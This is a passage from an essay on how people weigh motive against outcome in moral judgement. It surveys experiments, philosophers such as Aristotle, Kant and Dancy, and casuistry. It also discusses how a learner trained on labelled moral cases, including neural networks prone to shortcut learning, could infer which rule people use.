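The children also judged naughtiness and punishment differently. In their first answers, 53% of those asked about punishment would have punished an accident, while only 34% of those asked about naughtiness called the child naughty. For failed attempts, 56% would have punished the child and 77% called the child naughty. This difference was absent at age four, though many four-year-olds had trouble following the stories. It appeared at five and was widest at eight. Cushman and colleagues think that children first learn to judge wrongness by intention, and that this then limits whom they are willing to punish.

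Judgements about negligence could also explain the same change. *Mental states* (Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that young children often understand that a harm was unintended and condemn it anyway, perhaps because they think people ought to take care. Children judge accidents more harshly when the person was careless. From about age 60, adults again judge accidents more harshly, and they also infer more negligence.

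### Helping for selfish reasons

We can learn little from accidents and failed attempts about how people judge someone who does good for a bad reason, like the spiteful doctor who stops a fraud. *Tainted Altruism* (Newman and Cain, 2014) examines a closer case, although the people in its stories are selfish rather than malicious. In one story, a man spends several hours a week volunteering where a woman works because he wants to win her affection. Some participants read that she worked at a homeless shelter, and others read that it was a coffee shop. In both versions he does a good job.

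He scored lower when he helped homeless people at the shelter (4.75 on a nine-point scale of morality) than he did at the coffee shop (5.62), though his motive was the same in both places.

A third group read both versions, and their ratings of him did not differ reliably (5.11 at the shelter and 5.33 at the coffee shop). They rated the work at the shelter as clearly more beneficial (6.46 against 4.90), whereas the groups who read only one version had shown no reliable difference in their ratings of the benefits.

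Newman and Cain think the two versions bring different comparisons to mind. In their view, a selfish volunteer at a shelter makes people think of someone who volunteers out of kindness, and he looks bad by comparison, while the man in the coffee shop doesn't prompt that comparison. To test this, they described a businessman who spends millions to attract customers, either by giving to charity or by advertising. Participants rated him 5.70 when he donated and 6.34 when he advertised, a difference just short of the usual threshold for significance. When participants also read that he could have chosen the other option, the order reversed, with 6.53 for the donation and 5.49 for the advertising.

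In another experiment, participants imagined running a charity and chose between two fundraisers, one of whom took a percentage and usually raised more. Because of this reaction, they were willing to give up an average of about $173,000 in funds for the charity before they would hire that fundraiser. People who imagined raising money from investors for a corporation were willing to give up about $59,000.

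The last experiment only partly supports the claim that doing some good can look worse than doing none. The clothing company Gap had pledged half the profits from certain products to fight disease. People who read about the donation rated Gap's morality at 7.12. When the text added that Gap kept the other half, the rating fell to 5.93, close to the 5.86 from people who had read nothing about the campaign. Mentioning the profit therefore removed the moral credit for the donation but did not make Gap look less moral than if people had read nothing, although they did like the company less.

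Even so, the shelter result is a problem for any simple account of how people weigh motive. If people added points for a good motive to points for a good outcome, the same motive with a better outcome could never score lower, and reading a second story would not change the total.

Kupfer and colleagues report that people blame someone much less for a harm that was outside the person's control, but do not withhold praise in the same way for a benefit that was. People praise a helpful act more when they think it came from a real wish to help than when they think it was self-serving. Motive therefore seems to matter more to praise than control over the result does.

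### Approving the act and disliking the person

Some participants in these experiments may have been rating the man rather than his volunteering. Other studies have asked about the act and the person separately. Kupfer and colleagues describe a 2013 study by Uhlmann and colleagues in which participants thought badly of someone who wanted to kill one person to save others, even when they judged the killing to be morally right. Tannenbaum and colleagues also found a difference in 2011. Their participants thought a chief executive who asked for a marble table engraved with his own likeness was a worse person than one who asked for a cash bonus, though they called neither request wrong.

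One explanation is that people judge character to predict how someone will behave in other situations. A wish to kill is alarming even when killing is justified. For the same reason, a hospital could welcome the spiteful doctor's report and still not want to put her in charge of junior staff. This is roughly Ross's distinction between a right act and a morally bad action, and people seem able to draw it when a researcher asks the right questions.

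People find it harder to stop motive from affecting how they judge the other facts. In a 1992 study by Alicke, participants read about a driver who caused an accident while speeding home. Some read that he wanted to hide an anniversary present, others that he wanted to hide cocaine. The driving and the accident were the same, but participants attributed worse states of mind, such as recklessness, to the man with the cocaine. Someone who learns that the doctor loathed her colleague might similarly suspect that she hadn't checked the bills properly. That suspicion could well be reasonable, but her spite would then count against her twice, once as a motive and once as evidence of carelessness.

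### When intention counts for less

Young and Saxe (2011), in *When ignorance is no excuse*, compared harm with what psychologists call purity violations, such as incest or eating taboo substances. Participants rated how wrong it was to do things like poison someone or sleep with a sibling, either knowingly or by mistake. On a seven-point scale, the average rating for harm fell from 6.68 when it was deliberate to 2.05 when it was accidental, while the rating for incest fell only from 6.03 to 4.24.

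Later studies have cast doubt on this contrast. According to a review by Kupfer and colleagues, when researchers match the information about intention more carefully, intention matters equally for disgusting acts and harmful ones, and a study in Iran found the same. Kupfer is an author of both the review and some of these studies. Still, the review usefully distinguishes disgust at what happened from condemnation of the person. Seeing someone stabbed is horrifying even when it was an accident, but the horror doesn't stop people from excusing the accident.

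Barrett and colleagues (2016) found that people in Los Angeles and rural Ukraine paid more attention to states of mind than people in eight small-scale societies, where kinship ties are dense. Some Pacific societies hold that nobody can really know another person's thoughts, and anthropologists have described disputes there that were decided by what was done and what resulted. But in every society Barrett and colleagues studied, the use of intention varied from one scenario to another. Motive can also be decisive in a small-scale society. When Turkana cattle raiders accuse a man of desertion, they discuss whether he acted from cowardice before they punish him.

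Nobes and colleagues suggest that different views of carelessness could explain some of the cultural difference. In one of the stories, a man at a crowded party trips and bruises a stranger's eye. A later study by McNamara and colleagues found that people in Yasawa, Fiji, judged accidental harms of this kind more severely than failed attempts to do harm. They may care less about intention, or they may think people at a crowded party ought to look where they are going. The researchers did not measure perceived negligence, so the results fit both explanations.

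The same person can also give intention less weight at some times than at others. Kupfer and colleagues describe experiments in which people judge harmful acts while doing another demanding task. They still recognise which harms were accidents but condemn them more harshly, while their judgements of failed attempts to cause harm don't change. Excusing an accident seems to take effort that condemning a failed attempt does not, and this may affect people who label hundreds of cases in one sitting.

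How much weight people give to motive also depends on whom they are judging. When strong partisans in the United States learned that an offence was an accident or had a good reason behind it, they made less allowance for a political opponent than for someone on their own side. People also tend to think that their own group attacks others out of love for its members, and that other groups attack out of hatred. So two people can give motive the same weight and still reach opposite verdicts, because they disagree about what the motive was.

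Court decisions, another source of moral cases, also vary in how much they depend on a person's state of mind. Anglo-American criminal law usually requires proof of the defendant's state of mind, and it punishes intentional wrongdoing more than recklessness or negligence. But someone who breaks a contract is generally liable whatever they intended. In 1971 an English court held a learner driver to the standard of a qualified one, so doing her best was no defence.

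Kupfer and colleagues propose an evolutionary explanation for this variety, in which people consider a wrongdoer's state of mind when a more accurate verdict is worth the effort and the social risk, and otherwise judge more by results. It is worth finding out whether a friend meant to hurt you, because a mistake could end the friendship. A group under threat may do better to punish every serious harm, whatever the offender's reasons. The explanation fits the findings, but in their review Kupfer and colleagues largely infer the benefits and drawbacks from the patterns that these are supposed to explain. They also acknowledge that nobody has directly tested some of the links, such as whether people read a relative's intentions more kindly than a stranger's.

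Whatever the explanation, people share no single weighting of motive that a learner could copy, and averaging their verdicts would not create one. Brown's average sentence fell when his rival died of hazelnuts only because more people gave him no prison time. The rest were about as severe as before. A learner trained on the average would treat Brown a little more leniently, which neither group did.

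## Can moral skill come from cases rather than rules?

If people share no formula for weighing motive against outcome, good judges may not use one either. Aristotle suggests something similar in the *Nicomachean Ethics*, where he warns that generalisations about conduct hold only for the most part. He adds that it is hard to state in advance how far a person may go wrong before deserving blame, because that depends on the particular facts, where "judgment depends on perception". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) calls him the "forefather" of *particularism*, the view that sound moral judgement does not depend on general moral principles. Scholars disagree about whether he held that view himself.

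### Learning justice like the lyre

Aristotle compares virtue to a craft. People become builders by building and lyre players by playing the lyre, and they become just by doing just acts. People who practise badly become bad players, so a beginner needs a teacher. A child whose parents make her return a borrowed toy does a just act before she can see why it is just. If her upbringing goes well, she comes to understand why she should return what she borrows, and does so gladly.

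Aristotle uses an example from writing to explain how someone can do just acts without already being just. A person may write a correct sentence by luck or with prompting, but he is literate only if he writes it from his own knowledge. In the same way, someone acts justly only if he knows what he is doing, chooses the act for its own sake and does it from a settled character. By this standard, the spiteful doctor who reports a real fraud does a just act, but he doesn't act justly because his motive is spite.

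Aristotle expects practice to close that gap by changing what the learner enjoys and wants. He has little hope for people who only study the subject, and compares them to patients who listen carefully to their doctor but follow none of the instructions. He also observes that young people can be good at geometry but not yet wise about conduct, which takes experience of particular situations. A learner with a million recorded cases has information about many particular situations, but has not acted in any of them.

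### How a casuist reasons

Casuistry is a more bookish way of learning from cases. The classic casuists were mostly Catholic theologians of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries who worked out verdicts on difficult cases for priests hearing confession. Albert Jonsen and Stephen Toulmin defended their method in *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988). Both had worked with a United States commission on the ethics of medical research in the 1970s, where they noticed that members who agreed about particular cases often disagreed about the reasons.

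A casuist starts from a *paradigm case*, one so clear that no reasonable person disputes it. For accusations, this might be a doctor who invents a charge to ruin an innocent colleague. The casuist then changes the circumstances a little at a time, using a traditional list of questions: who, what, where, when, why, how and by what means. The doctor might believe the charge but not have checked it, or she might have checked it and found it true but report it out of hatred. As the cases move further from the paradigm, the casuist's certainty gives way to what the tradition called a "probable" opinion, meaning one supported by good arguments or respected authorities. The casuist ends up with both a verdict on the case and an estimate of how far to trust it, while a training label that says only "wrong" omits the estimate.

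The difficulty is deciding which similarities matter. The true but spiteful report resembles the invented charge in its malice and an honest report in its truth. Whether it is closer to the invented charge or the honest report depends on what makes the invented charge wrong, and comparison alone can't settle that. Jonsen and Toulmin reply that paradigms come with maxims, and that experienced people can weigh competing similarities. That seems true of how committees and courts work, but it relies on general statements again.

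Casuistry also shows how a method that takes motive seriously can go wrong. In his *Provincial Letters* (1656–57), Blaise Pascal mocked Jesuit casuists for "directing the intention". Under this teaching, a gentleman could accept a duel if he turned his mind from revenge to defending his honour. This changed only how he described his aim, not the act or the likely death. Jonsen and Toulmin accept that some casuists were lax, but they blame the abuse of the method rather than the method itself.

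### Reasons that change sides

Jonathan Dancy, the best-known particularist, has a more radical view. *Moral Generalism and Moral Particularism* (Väyrynen 2023) quotes his claim that moral thought and judgement don't depend on a suitable supply of principles. Dancy can allow that morality shows some patterns, but he denies that anything depends on them.

Dancy's main argument rests on *holism* about reasons, the view that a fact can be a reason against an action in one case but not in another. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* gives the example of lying. In ordinary life, the fact that a statement is a lie is a reason against making it. In a bluffing game, where the rules allow players to deceive each other, it may be no reason against, and may even be a reason in favour, because lying makes the game more fun. Many of Dancy's opponents also accept that a reason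 against lying can be outweighed, as when a lie saves a life. The holist makes the stronger claim that in the game there is no reason against lying that needs to be outweighed.

Väyrynen also gives the example of pleasure. An act is often better for giving somebody pleasure, but it may be no better for pleasing a sadist who enjoys his victim's pain. If so, the spiteful doctor's delight in the investigation does not count in favour of her report. A learner who had concluded from thousands of cases that pleasure counts in favour of an act would misjudge her case.

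Some philosophers reply that a reason, once fully described, always counts the same way. Killing may count for or against an act, but killing a little girl merely for fun always counts against it. Particularists object that "merely for fun" describes the agent's motive, while a moral principle should be about acts. This objection depends on the separation of act from motive that Mill and Ross defended, so anyone who agrees with Sverdlik that a motive can make an act wrong has no reason to accept the objection.

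Even if holism is true, particularism doesn't follow, because a principle can mention the circumstances. "Lying counts against an act, except in a game whose players have agreed to it" is still a principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Kant as an example. He arguably thought that the happiness an act brings counts in its favour only when the act is consistent with the moral law, so he was a holist about happiness who firmly believed in principles. Dancy answers that if reasons are holistic, any principle that covered every case would be a "cosmic accident".

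A learner's practical concern is how long the list of exceptions would be. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge argue that nobody could judge new cases reliably unless a limited number of considerations mattered and their force changed with circumstances in regular ways. Their critics say this assumes an unrealistically wise judge. Moral skill might cover a wide range of cases without a complete set of principles, and fail when a case is completely new. This fairly describes how many people reacted to the first heart transplants. If moral skill works this way, we should expect any learner, human or not, to have trouble outside the range of its examples.

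### Kant on examples

Kant argues in the *Groundwork* that nothing could serve morality worse than deriving it from examples, because people must first judge each example by moral principles to find out whether it deserves to be a model. He says people can recognise even Jesus as good only by comparing him with an idea of moral perfection that they already have.

He was also sceptical about what examples can show. He says experience can't establish with certainty that anyone has ever acted purely from duty, since hidden self-interest could have influenced any action.

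Yet Kant also thought that principles alone would never make a good judge. In the *Critique of Pure Reason* he argues that judgement, the ability to tell whether a case falls under a rule, can't come from rules, because applying each rule would require another rule, without end. He concludes that judgement is a talent that people can practise but nobody can teach. A physician may know many excellent rules and still misapply them because he lacks this talent or has had too little training on examples and real patients. Kant says that examples sharpen judgement but also tempt people to use rules as formulas.

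The *Critique of Practical Reason* similarly advises teachers to search biographies for examples of duty and have pupils compare similar acts done in different circumstances. Kant sketches an exercise for a ten-year-old about an honest man under pressure to join in slandering an innocent person, such as Anne Boleyn. First the slanderers offer the man gifts. Then his friends threaten to drop him, and finally his prince threatens his freedom and his life. He refuses each time. Because he has more to lose with each refusal, the boy gets steadily better evidence of the man's motive, and the boy's approval turns into admiration. Feeling that admiration may itself teach him something.

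The passages are consistent because Kant thinks people get the moral standard from reason and learn to apply it from cases. Anyone who doubts that reason supplies the standard has to explain how a learner could get it from cases.

### Must there be a pattern to learn?

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argued in 2000 that particularists can't explain how people learn the word "right" from a limited number of cases and then apply it to new ones, when there is no limit to the number of acts it might correctly describe. They conclude that right acts must have something in common that learners can recognise, because otherwise no number of past cases would help with the next one. A true statement of what right acts have in common would be a moral principle, whether or not anyone could put it into words.

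Dancy replied by drawing on the psychologist Eleanor Rosch's work on prototypes. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the idea, people learn the word "bird" from typical features such as flying, feathers and wings. No such feature belongs to every bird, since penguins can't fly and some chicks have no feathers, but people still call them birds because they have enough of the typical features. Dancy thinks people could learn "right" in the same way.

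This shows that a learner doesn't need a single feature shared by every case. The learner may still need a pattern, though, since closeness to a prototype is itself a loose pattern. The analogy is also weakest for cases where motive and outcome conflict. The spiteful doctor's report has typical features of a right act, because it is true and stops a fraud, and a typical feature of a wrong one, because it is malicious. Adding up these features won't show whether the malice counts against the act or only against the doctor. A learner who relied on prototypes would presumably do well when motive and outcome agree and badly when they don't. This is partly an experimental question, and the philosopher Marcello Guarini later trained a small neural network on moral cases to explore it.

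Particularists also point out that experienced people quickly see what to do without consulting any principle. But a fluent speaker can see at once that a sentence is ungrammatical, although grammar has rules that few speakers could state. John Mikhail, a legal philosopher, thinks moral judgement works in much the same way.

### Few examples, fine distinctions

Mikhail's *Elements of Moral Cognition* (2011) takes its model from the linguist Noam Chomsky, who argued that children hear too little speech to work out the grammar of their language unless they are born with some of its principles. In one of Mikhail's test cases, a runaway train is about to kill five people, and a bystander can divert it on to a loop of track that leads back towards them. In one version, the body of a heavy man on the loop would stop the train. In the other, a heavy object would stop it, and the man is standing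 in front of the object. He dies either way if the train is diverted, but people are more willing to let the bystander divert it in the second version, where his death is a side effect rather than the means of saving the five.

Few parents teach their children this distinction, and most people who draw it can't explain it. Mikhail argues that people unconsciously break an act down into its ends, means and side effects, and then apply rules to that analysis, including a version of the doctrine of double effect. By the age of three or four, children use intention to tell acts apart. Since neither instruction nor example seems rich enough to have taught them all this, he concludes that some of the principles are innate.

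The argument depends on how much a learner can extract from a few examples. In *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, Nichols, Kumar and colleagues (2016) argue that a learner can extract a great deal, because of what statisticians call the *size principle*. Suppose a friend rolls a die out of sight, either four-sided or ten-sided, and reads out 3, 2, 3 and 1. The probability of that sequence is (1/4)⁴, or 1 in 256, with a four-sided die and (1/10)⁴, or 1 in 10,000, with a ten-sided die. If the two dice were equally likely to begin with, the four-sided one is now about 39 times as likely as the other. Both dice could produce the sequence, but with a ten-sided die it would be a strange coincidence that no roll was above 4.

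The same reasoning works for rules. A child learning a rule about toys on a shelf may not know whether it forbids only putting toys there or also leaving them there when someone else has put them there. Suppose that under the wider rule both kinds of offence would be equally common, and that the child hears about five offences, in each of which somebody put a toy on the shelf. The chance of that is (1/2)⁵, or 1 in 32, under the wider rule, while under the narrower rule it is certain. The examples therefore favour the narrower rule by 32 to 1, although nobody has told the child that leaving toys there is allowed. *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* suggests that children could use this reasoning to learn, from limited and ambiguous evidence, rules narrower than a utilitarian rule, which would forbid the bad result however it came about.

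Nichols and colleagues showed participants a single violation of an unfamiliar rule, in which someone intentionally caused the forbidden outcome. Participants had to work out what else the rule covered. *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules* (Ayars and Nichols, 2017) reports that this one example was enough for them to infer that the rule prohibited causing the outcome but not merely allowing it.

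That is more than the size principle predicts by itself. In the toy example, one offence favours the narrower rule by only 2 to 1. The participants must have leaned towards rules of that kind from the start, and Mikhail's supporters could say the leaning is innate. Ayars and Nichols propose that people learn it. Most of the rules people meet forbid doing something, so they come to expect the next rule to do the same. The philosopher Nelson Goodman called this second-level generalisation an *overhypothesis*. For example, someone who has opened several bags of marbles and found each bag to be all one colour will guess the colour of all the marbles in a new bag after seeing just one.

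The experiment can't show which of these explanations is right, because anyone old enough to take part has already encountered many rules. It does weaken Mikhail's claim that the examples are too poor to learn from, since a learner who has worked out what rules are usually like needs very few examples of a new one. But the statistical account assumes that the offences a child hears about are a fair sample. If adults mostly scold children for acts, because omissions are harder to notice, the child will learn the narrower rule whether or not it is right. The experiment also concerns the distinction between causing and allowing, which people could learn perfectly without learning anything about spite.

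### Do people taught with cases get better?

In the 1960s and 1970s, the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg and his followers brought moral dilemmas into classrooms, where students argued about whether, for example, a man may steal a drug to save his dying wife. Schlaefli, Rest and Thoma pooled 55 studies of such discussions and other kinds of moral education in *Does Moral Education Improve Moral Judgment?* (1985). Dilemma discussion had a modest positive effect. Programmes lasting about 3 to 12 weeks worked best, and adults aged 24 and over gained more than younger people.

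All 55 studies used the Defining Issues Test, which Rest had devised. People read dilemmas and rank a list of considerations by importance, and they score higher if they favour principle over self-interest or convention. Someone's score could rise without their verdicts getting better. The test is also an awkward measure for the dispute about rules, because people who have learned from cases score higher if they think in terms of principles.

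Later reviews cover more outcomes. *Education is Effective in Improving Students' Ethical and Moral Outcomes* (Basarkod, Cahill and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 66 randomised trials with 9,978 students, from primary school to university. Taught students scored 0.54 standard deviations higher than control groups on measures of moral sensitivity, judgement, motivation and character. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average taught student did better than about 70% of control students. Brown, McGrath and colleagues (2023) found a smaller average effect, 0.24, across 214 studies of character education, a broad category that includes dilemma discussion, mentoring and lessons in solving social problems.

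These averages don't isolate the effect of cases. Basarkod and colleagues found that teaching with student discussion worked better than teaching that only passed on information, including in trials that directly compared two kinds of ethics teaching. Discussion may therefore matter more than the cases. Students who argue about a dilemma have to give reasons and answer objections, while students who only read the case and its verdict don't.

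A recent trial gives similar evidence. Gasser, Preisig and colleagues (2026), in *Improving children's collective and individual moral reasoning through small-group discussions*, randomly assigned 41 Swiss school classes to either their usual language lessons or a year of small-group discussions of four children's books about friends who exclude others. The teachers learned to let the children run the discussions. Afterwards, all 704 children discussed and wrote about new stories in which fairness conflicted with loyalty to friends. Those who had discussed the books gave about 1.67 times as many moral justifications in their essays as the others, and more often considered both fairness and loyalty. They also made about half as many unsupported claims in their discussions. However, the new stories were of a familiar kind, and the trial had no group that read the books without discussing them.

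None of this shows that anyone behaved differently. *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2020) tested for a change in behavior among 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes at the University of California, Riverside. About half read an article against eating factory-farmed meat, discussed it for 50 minutes and received a link to an optional video. The others did the same with an article on giving to charity. Cokelet and Singer expected the first group to buy less meat. Schwitzgebel expected no detectable difference, because he had found earlier that philosophy professors condemn eating meat more often than other professors do but report eating about as much of it.

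Schwitzgebel was wrong. The researchers obtained 13,642 campus food receipts from 495 of the students. Before the class, 52% of purchases of at least $4.99 in both groups included meat. Afterwards, the figure fell to 45% for students who had studied meat and stayed at 52% for the others. In a questionnaire, 43% of the students who had studied meat agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of the others.

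The teaching assistants who led the discussions of meat were all vegetarians, so students may have been responding to them and not to the arguments. In *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (2023), the same researchers used assistants with varied diets and showed a film about factory farms to only half the discussion groups. Meat fell from 30% to 23% of purchases among 113 students and stayed level among 226 students who weren't taking the classes. The film had no detectable effect on students' opinions, though it may have strengthened the effect on what they bought. It is uncertain how long such effects last. Schwitzgebel and colleagues describe a study by Jalil and colleagues at another college, where a class on the climate and health effects of meat reduced meat purchases from about 58% to 54%, but they had returned to roughly their old level by the end of the year.

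These are the best data on whether ethics teaching changes behaviour, and they support principles more than cases. The article the students read argues that enjoying the taste of meat can't justify the suffering of factory-farmed animals. Students had to apply this general claim to their own lunch, a skill that Kant thought people could practise but not be taught. The receipts can't show why a student stopped buying burgers. The argument may have persuaded one student, the film may have put off another, and a third may have wanted to impress the teaching assistant.

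## Which cases must a learner see before it can pick out motive?

Several rules can fit every recorded verdict in a collection, so a learner trained on that collection can't tell which rule people were using. Similarly, a receipt for a cheese sandwich is consistent with many reasons for not buying meat.

### Four rules that agree on most cases

Suppose for now that every motive and every outcome is simply good or bad, that the learner knows both, and that each case has the label "acceptable" or "unacceptable". Four simple rules could lie behind the labels:

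| An act is acceptable if | Good motive, good outcome | Bad motive, bad outcome | Good motive, bad outcome | Bad motive, good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the motive is good | Acceptable | Unacceptable | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
| the outcome is good | Acceptable | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Acceptable |
| both are good | Acceptable | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |
| either is good | Acceptable | Unacceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable |

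The rules agree whenever motive and outcome match, so even a million matched cases couldn't separate them.

Cases in which motive and outcome conflict can show which rule people use. If people call the dutiful doctor's report acceptable although it ruined an innocent man, they are either judging by motive alone or accepting any act with a good motive or a good outcome. If they call it unacceptable, they are judging by outcome alone or requiring both. If they call the spiteful doctor's act acceptable because it stopped a fraud, they are judging by outcome alone or accepting any act with a good motive or a good outcome. If they call it unacceptable, they are judging by motive alone or requiring both. Only the two verdicts together identify a single rule. A learner that saw thousands of cases like the dutiful doctor's but none like the spiteful doctor's could learn whether a good motive is enough,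 but not whether it is necessary.

Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, ran a version of this test with pictures. They trained neural networks on simple shapes whose colour, form and size all predicted the label perfectly. Then they recombined the features so that the label a network gave to, say, a small blue triangle showed which feature it was using. All three types of network relied more on colour than on form or size, and two relied on it almost completely. With photographs of faces, the networks tended to use ethnicity more than gender or age.

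The labels gave no reason to prefer colour. Scimeca and colleagues argue that many more settings of a network's internal numbers produce a simple rule than a complicated one, so training is more likely to arrive at a simple one. In a written moral case, the outcome is often the easier cue, because the last line may state it, while the reader may have to work out the motive from several details. But if the text includes the phrase "out of spite", motive could be just as easy.

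### How many mismatched cases are enough?

A learner can get motive wrong and still score well. Suppose that motive and outcome match in 950 of 1,000 cases, both good or both bad. Of the other 50, half have a good motive and a bad outcome, like the dutiful doctors, and half have the reverse. Every case is correctly labelled by motive alone. A learner that judges only by outcome gets the 950 matched cases right and scores 95%. One that requires both a good motive and a good outcome fails only on the 25 dutiful doctors and scores 97.5%.

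If 5% of the labels are random errors, the correct label on a mismatched case has a probability of 0.95 under the motive rule and 0.05 under the outcome rule. One correctly labelled mismatched case therefore favours the motive rule by 19 to 1, two by 361 to 1, and three by 6,859 to 1. A wrongly labelled mismatched case cancels a correctly labelled one, and matched cases favour neither rule. A learner that initially gives the two rules equal weight therefore needs very few mismatched cases. Even a learner that initially gives the outcome rule 1,000 times more weight would favour the motive rule after three correctly labelled mismatched cases.

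For people, the starting weights may depend on the rules they already know. Ayars and Nichols showed participants either laws that punish people only for what they do on purpose or laws that also punish accidents. Participants who saw the second kind were more likely to expect a new rule to cover accidents too.

Neural networks don't usually compare rules in this way. Training adjusts them to reduce their average error, and a network that ignores all 50 mismatched cases in the error-free set loses only five percentage points of accuracy. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) use the word *shortcut* for a rule that does well on standard tests but fails in harder conditions. They suggest that people and animals may learn shortcuts too.

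*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment that closely resembles the invented example. The researchers pasted photographs of waterbirds and landbirds on to backgrounds of water or land, usually the matching one. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures showed a waterbird on land. The trained network was right about 97.3% of new pictures on average, but only 60.0% in the worst-scoring combination of bird and background. It had got every training picture right, so it had apparently memorised the exceptions without learning much from them. When the researchers changed the settings so that the network could no longer fit the training pictures perfectly, accuracy in the worst group fell to 21.3% in one version and 6.7% in another, while average accuracy stayed above 93%.

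Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, explain part of this mathematically for a simplified kind of network. The error that remains for a feature after training time *t* is proportional to e^(−ηλt), where η is the speed of learning and λ is larger for features that mark out larger groups of cases. The network therefore learns what works for the matched cases faster than it learns what the mismatched ones require. If λ were ten times as large for the first as for the second (another invented number), the second error would still be at 63% of its original size when the first had fallen to 1%. Lim and colleagues also found that the larger groups can keep more influence on the network's answers after training.

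A learner can favour an easy cue over a more reliable one. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) describes experiments in which one cue predicted the label 90% of the time and another 85%, but the second was 64 times stronger in the input. Networks relied on the second cue more than they should have, and deeper networks did so even more. A moral learner could therefore favour outcome even if motive predicted the labels better.

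Sagawa and colleagues had more success when they trained the network to do as well as possible on its worst group. This raised the 21.3% accuracy to 84.6% and the 6.7% to 86.0%. But they had to know which group each training picture belonged to, which for moral cases would mean recording the motive in every one. The learner might also master only the mismatched cases it has seen. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports that most methods of this kind became notably less accurate when the species in the rare group changed. A learner trained on spiteful doctors might similarly fail on greedy ones.

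The order of training matters as well. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) found that networks relied less on an easy cue if it had predicted the labels poorly early in training. Later fine-tuning on examples where the cue worked well could quickly undo the benefit. If moral training works the same way, a balanced set of cases would offer little protection against later training on ordinary ones.

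### When the labels follow the outcome

So far the labels have followed motive except for random errors. But people's judgements of blame and punishment often depend partly on outcomes, which makes some labels depart from motive systematically. Suppose the annotators, who supply the labels, follow outcome in 60% of the 50 mismatched cases, so that 30 labels fit the outcome rule and 20 fit the motive rule. If the matched cases all have the expected labels, the outcome rule agrees with 980 of the 1,000 labels and the motive rule with 970, so a learner that maximises accuracy will choose the outcome rule.

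Weighing the odds makes matters worse if the learner still assumes 5% random error. It would then favour the outcome rule by 19¹⁰ to 1, or about six trillion to one, and more cases with the same 60% split would make it even more confident. A more cautious learner could allow for annotators who use different rules, and find that neither rule fits the mismatched cases well. It would then describe the annotators accurately, but their labels wouldn't show which annotators to follow.

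### Inferring a motive nobody states

Most records don't include why someone acted, so a learner has to infer the motive from the other recorded facts. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 10% of doctors who report a colleague have a bad motive. A record shows that the doctor also benefited from her report, perhaps by getting the post her colleague wanted. Assume that the doctor benefits in 90% of reports with a bad motive and 30% of those with a good one.

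Of 100 doctors who report a colleague, ten have a bad motive, and nine of those benefit. The other 90 have a good motive, and 27 of those benefit. So 36 doctors benefit, and the probability that a doctor who benefits has a bad motive is 9/36, or 0.25. Learning of the promotion raises the probability of a bad motive from 0.1 to 0.25, but a good motive is still three times as likely. A second, independent clue of the same strength would make the two equally likely.

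This uncertainty weakens the evidence that a label provides. Suppose the promoted doctor's report stopped a fraud, and an annotator who knew her motive labelled it "unacceptable". The learner doesn't know her motive and puts the probability that it was bad at 0.25. If annotators judge by motive, with 5% random error, the probability of that label is (0.25 × 0.95) + (0.75 × 0.05), or 0.275. If they judge by outcome, with the same error rate, it is 0.05. The label is therefore 5.5 times as likely under the motive rule as under the outcome rule, compared with 19 times as likely when the learner knows that the motive was bad.

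Annotators also often have only the record, and people seem to presume good intentions. In *Presumed Innocent?*, Levine, Mikhail and Leslie (2018) told participants about Hank, who diverts a runaway train away from five people and towards one. When the story didn't mention his intention, 59 of 60 participants said he acted to save the five and not to kill the one. Perhaps they reasoned that a murderer would have let the train kill more people, so the researchers changed the story to have Hank divert the train away from one person and towards five. Even then, 54 of 57 people said he was trying to save the one, although only 17 thought he was permitted to do it. Children aged three to six made the same presumption, though less strongly, in a story about a squirrel and some cookies.

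These experiments concern intention, but a similar presumption about motive would deprive the learner of one of the two kinds of mismatched case it needs. If annotators assume that the spiteful doctor had a good motive, her successful report looks like a matched case, acceptable under all four rules. A report that ruins an innocent colleague still looks mismatched, but without the other kind of case, the learner couldn't tell the motive rule from the rule that accepts either a good motive or a good outcome.

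*Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making* (Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2015) presents a mathematical model of how people infer intention from a choice. The model links the agent's options to their effects, and the effects to the value the agent places on them. It then removes an effect and calculates whether the agent would still have made the same choice. If the choice changes, the model treats the effect as intended rather than as a side effect.

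A bystander diverts a train from five people on to a side track, where it kills one man. He would still divert the train if the man would survive, so the death is a side effect. He would have no reason to divert it if the five weren't there, so he intends to save them. In Mikhail's loop case, only the man's body can stop the train. Diverting it would be pointless if it didn't hit him, so the bystander intends the train to hit the man. By this test he still doesn't intend the man's death, because a collision that the man survived would also have stopped the train. This is the problem of closeness, which also arose with the terror bomber.

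An observer usually doesn't know what the agent values, so the model simulates many possible agents. Most of them want the people on the tracks to live, and a few want them dead. The model computes what each would do and keeps those who would make the same choice as the real agent. The proportion of these who intended harm is its estimate of the probability that the real agent did. This is the same calculation as the one about the promoted doctor, on a larger scale.

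Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues compared the model's judgements with those of 100 people on eleven versions of the story, which put different numbers of strangers, or the agent's brother, on the tracks. In every version, people were more likely to say that the agent acted to save than to kill. Their suspicion that he meant to kill was strongest when diverting the train saved no extra lives or sent it towards his brother. The model's predictions correlated at 0.97 with people's average answers, where 1 is a perfect fit. To estimate permissibility, the model gave inferred intention 80% of the weight and the numbers of people saved and killed 20%.

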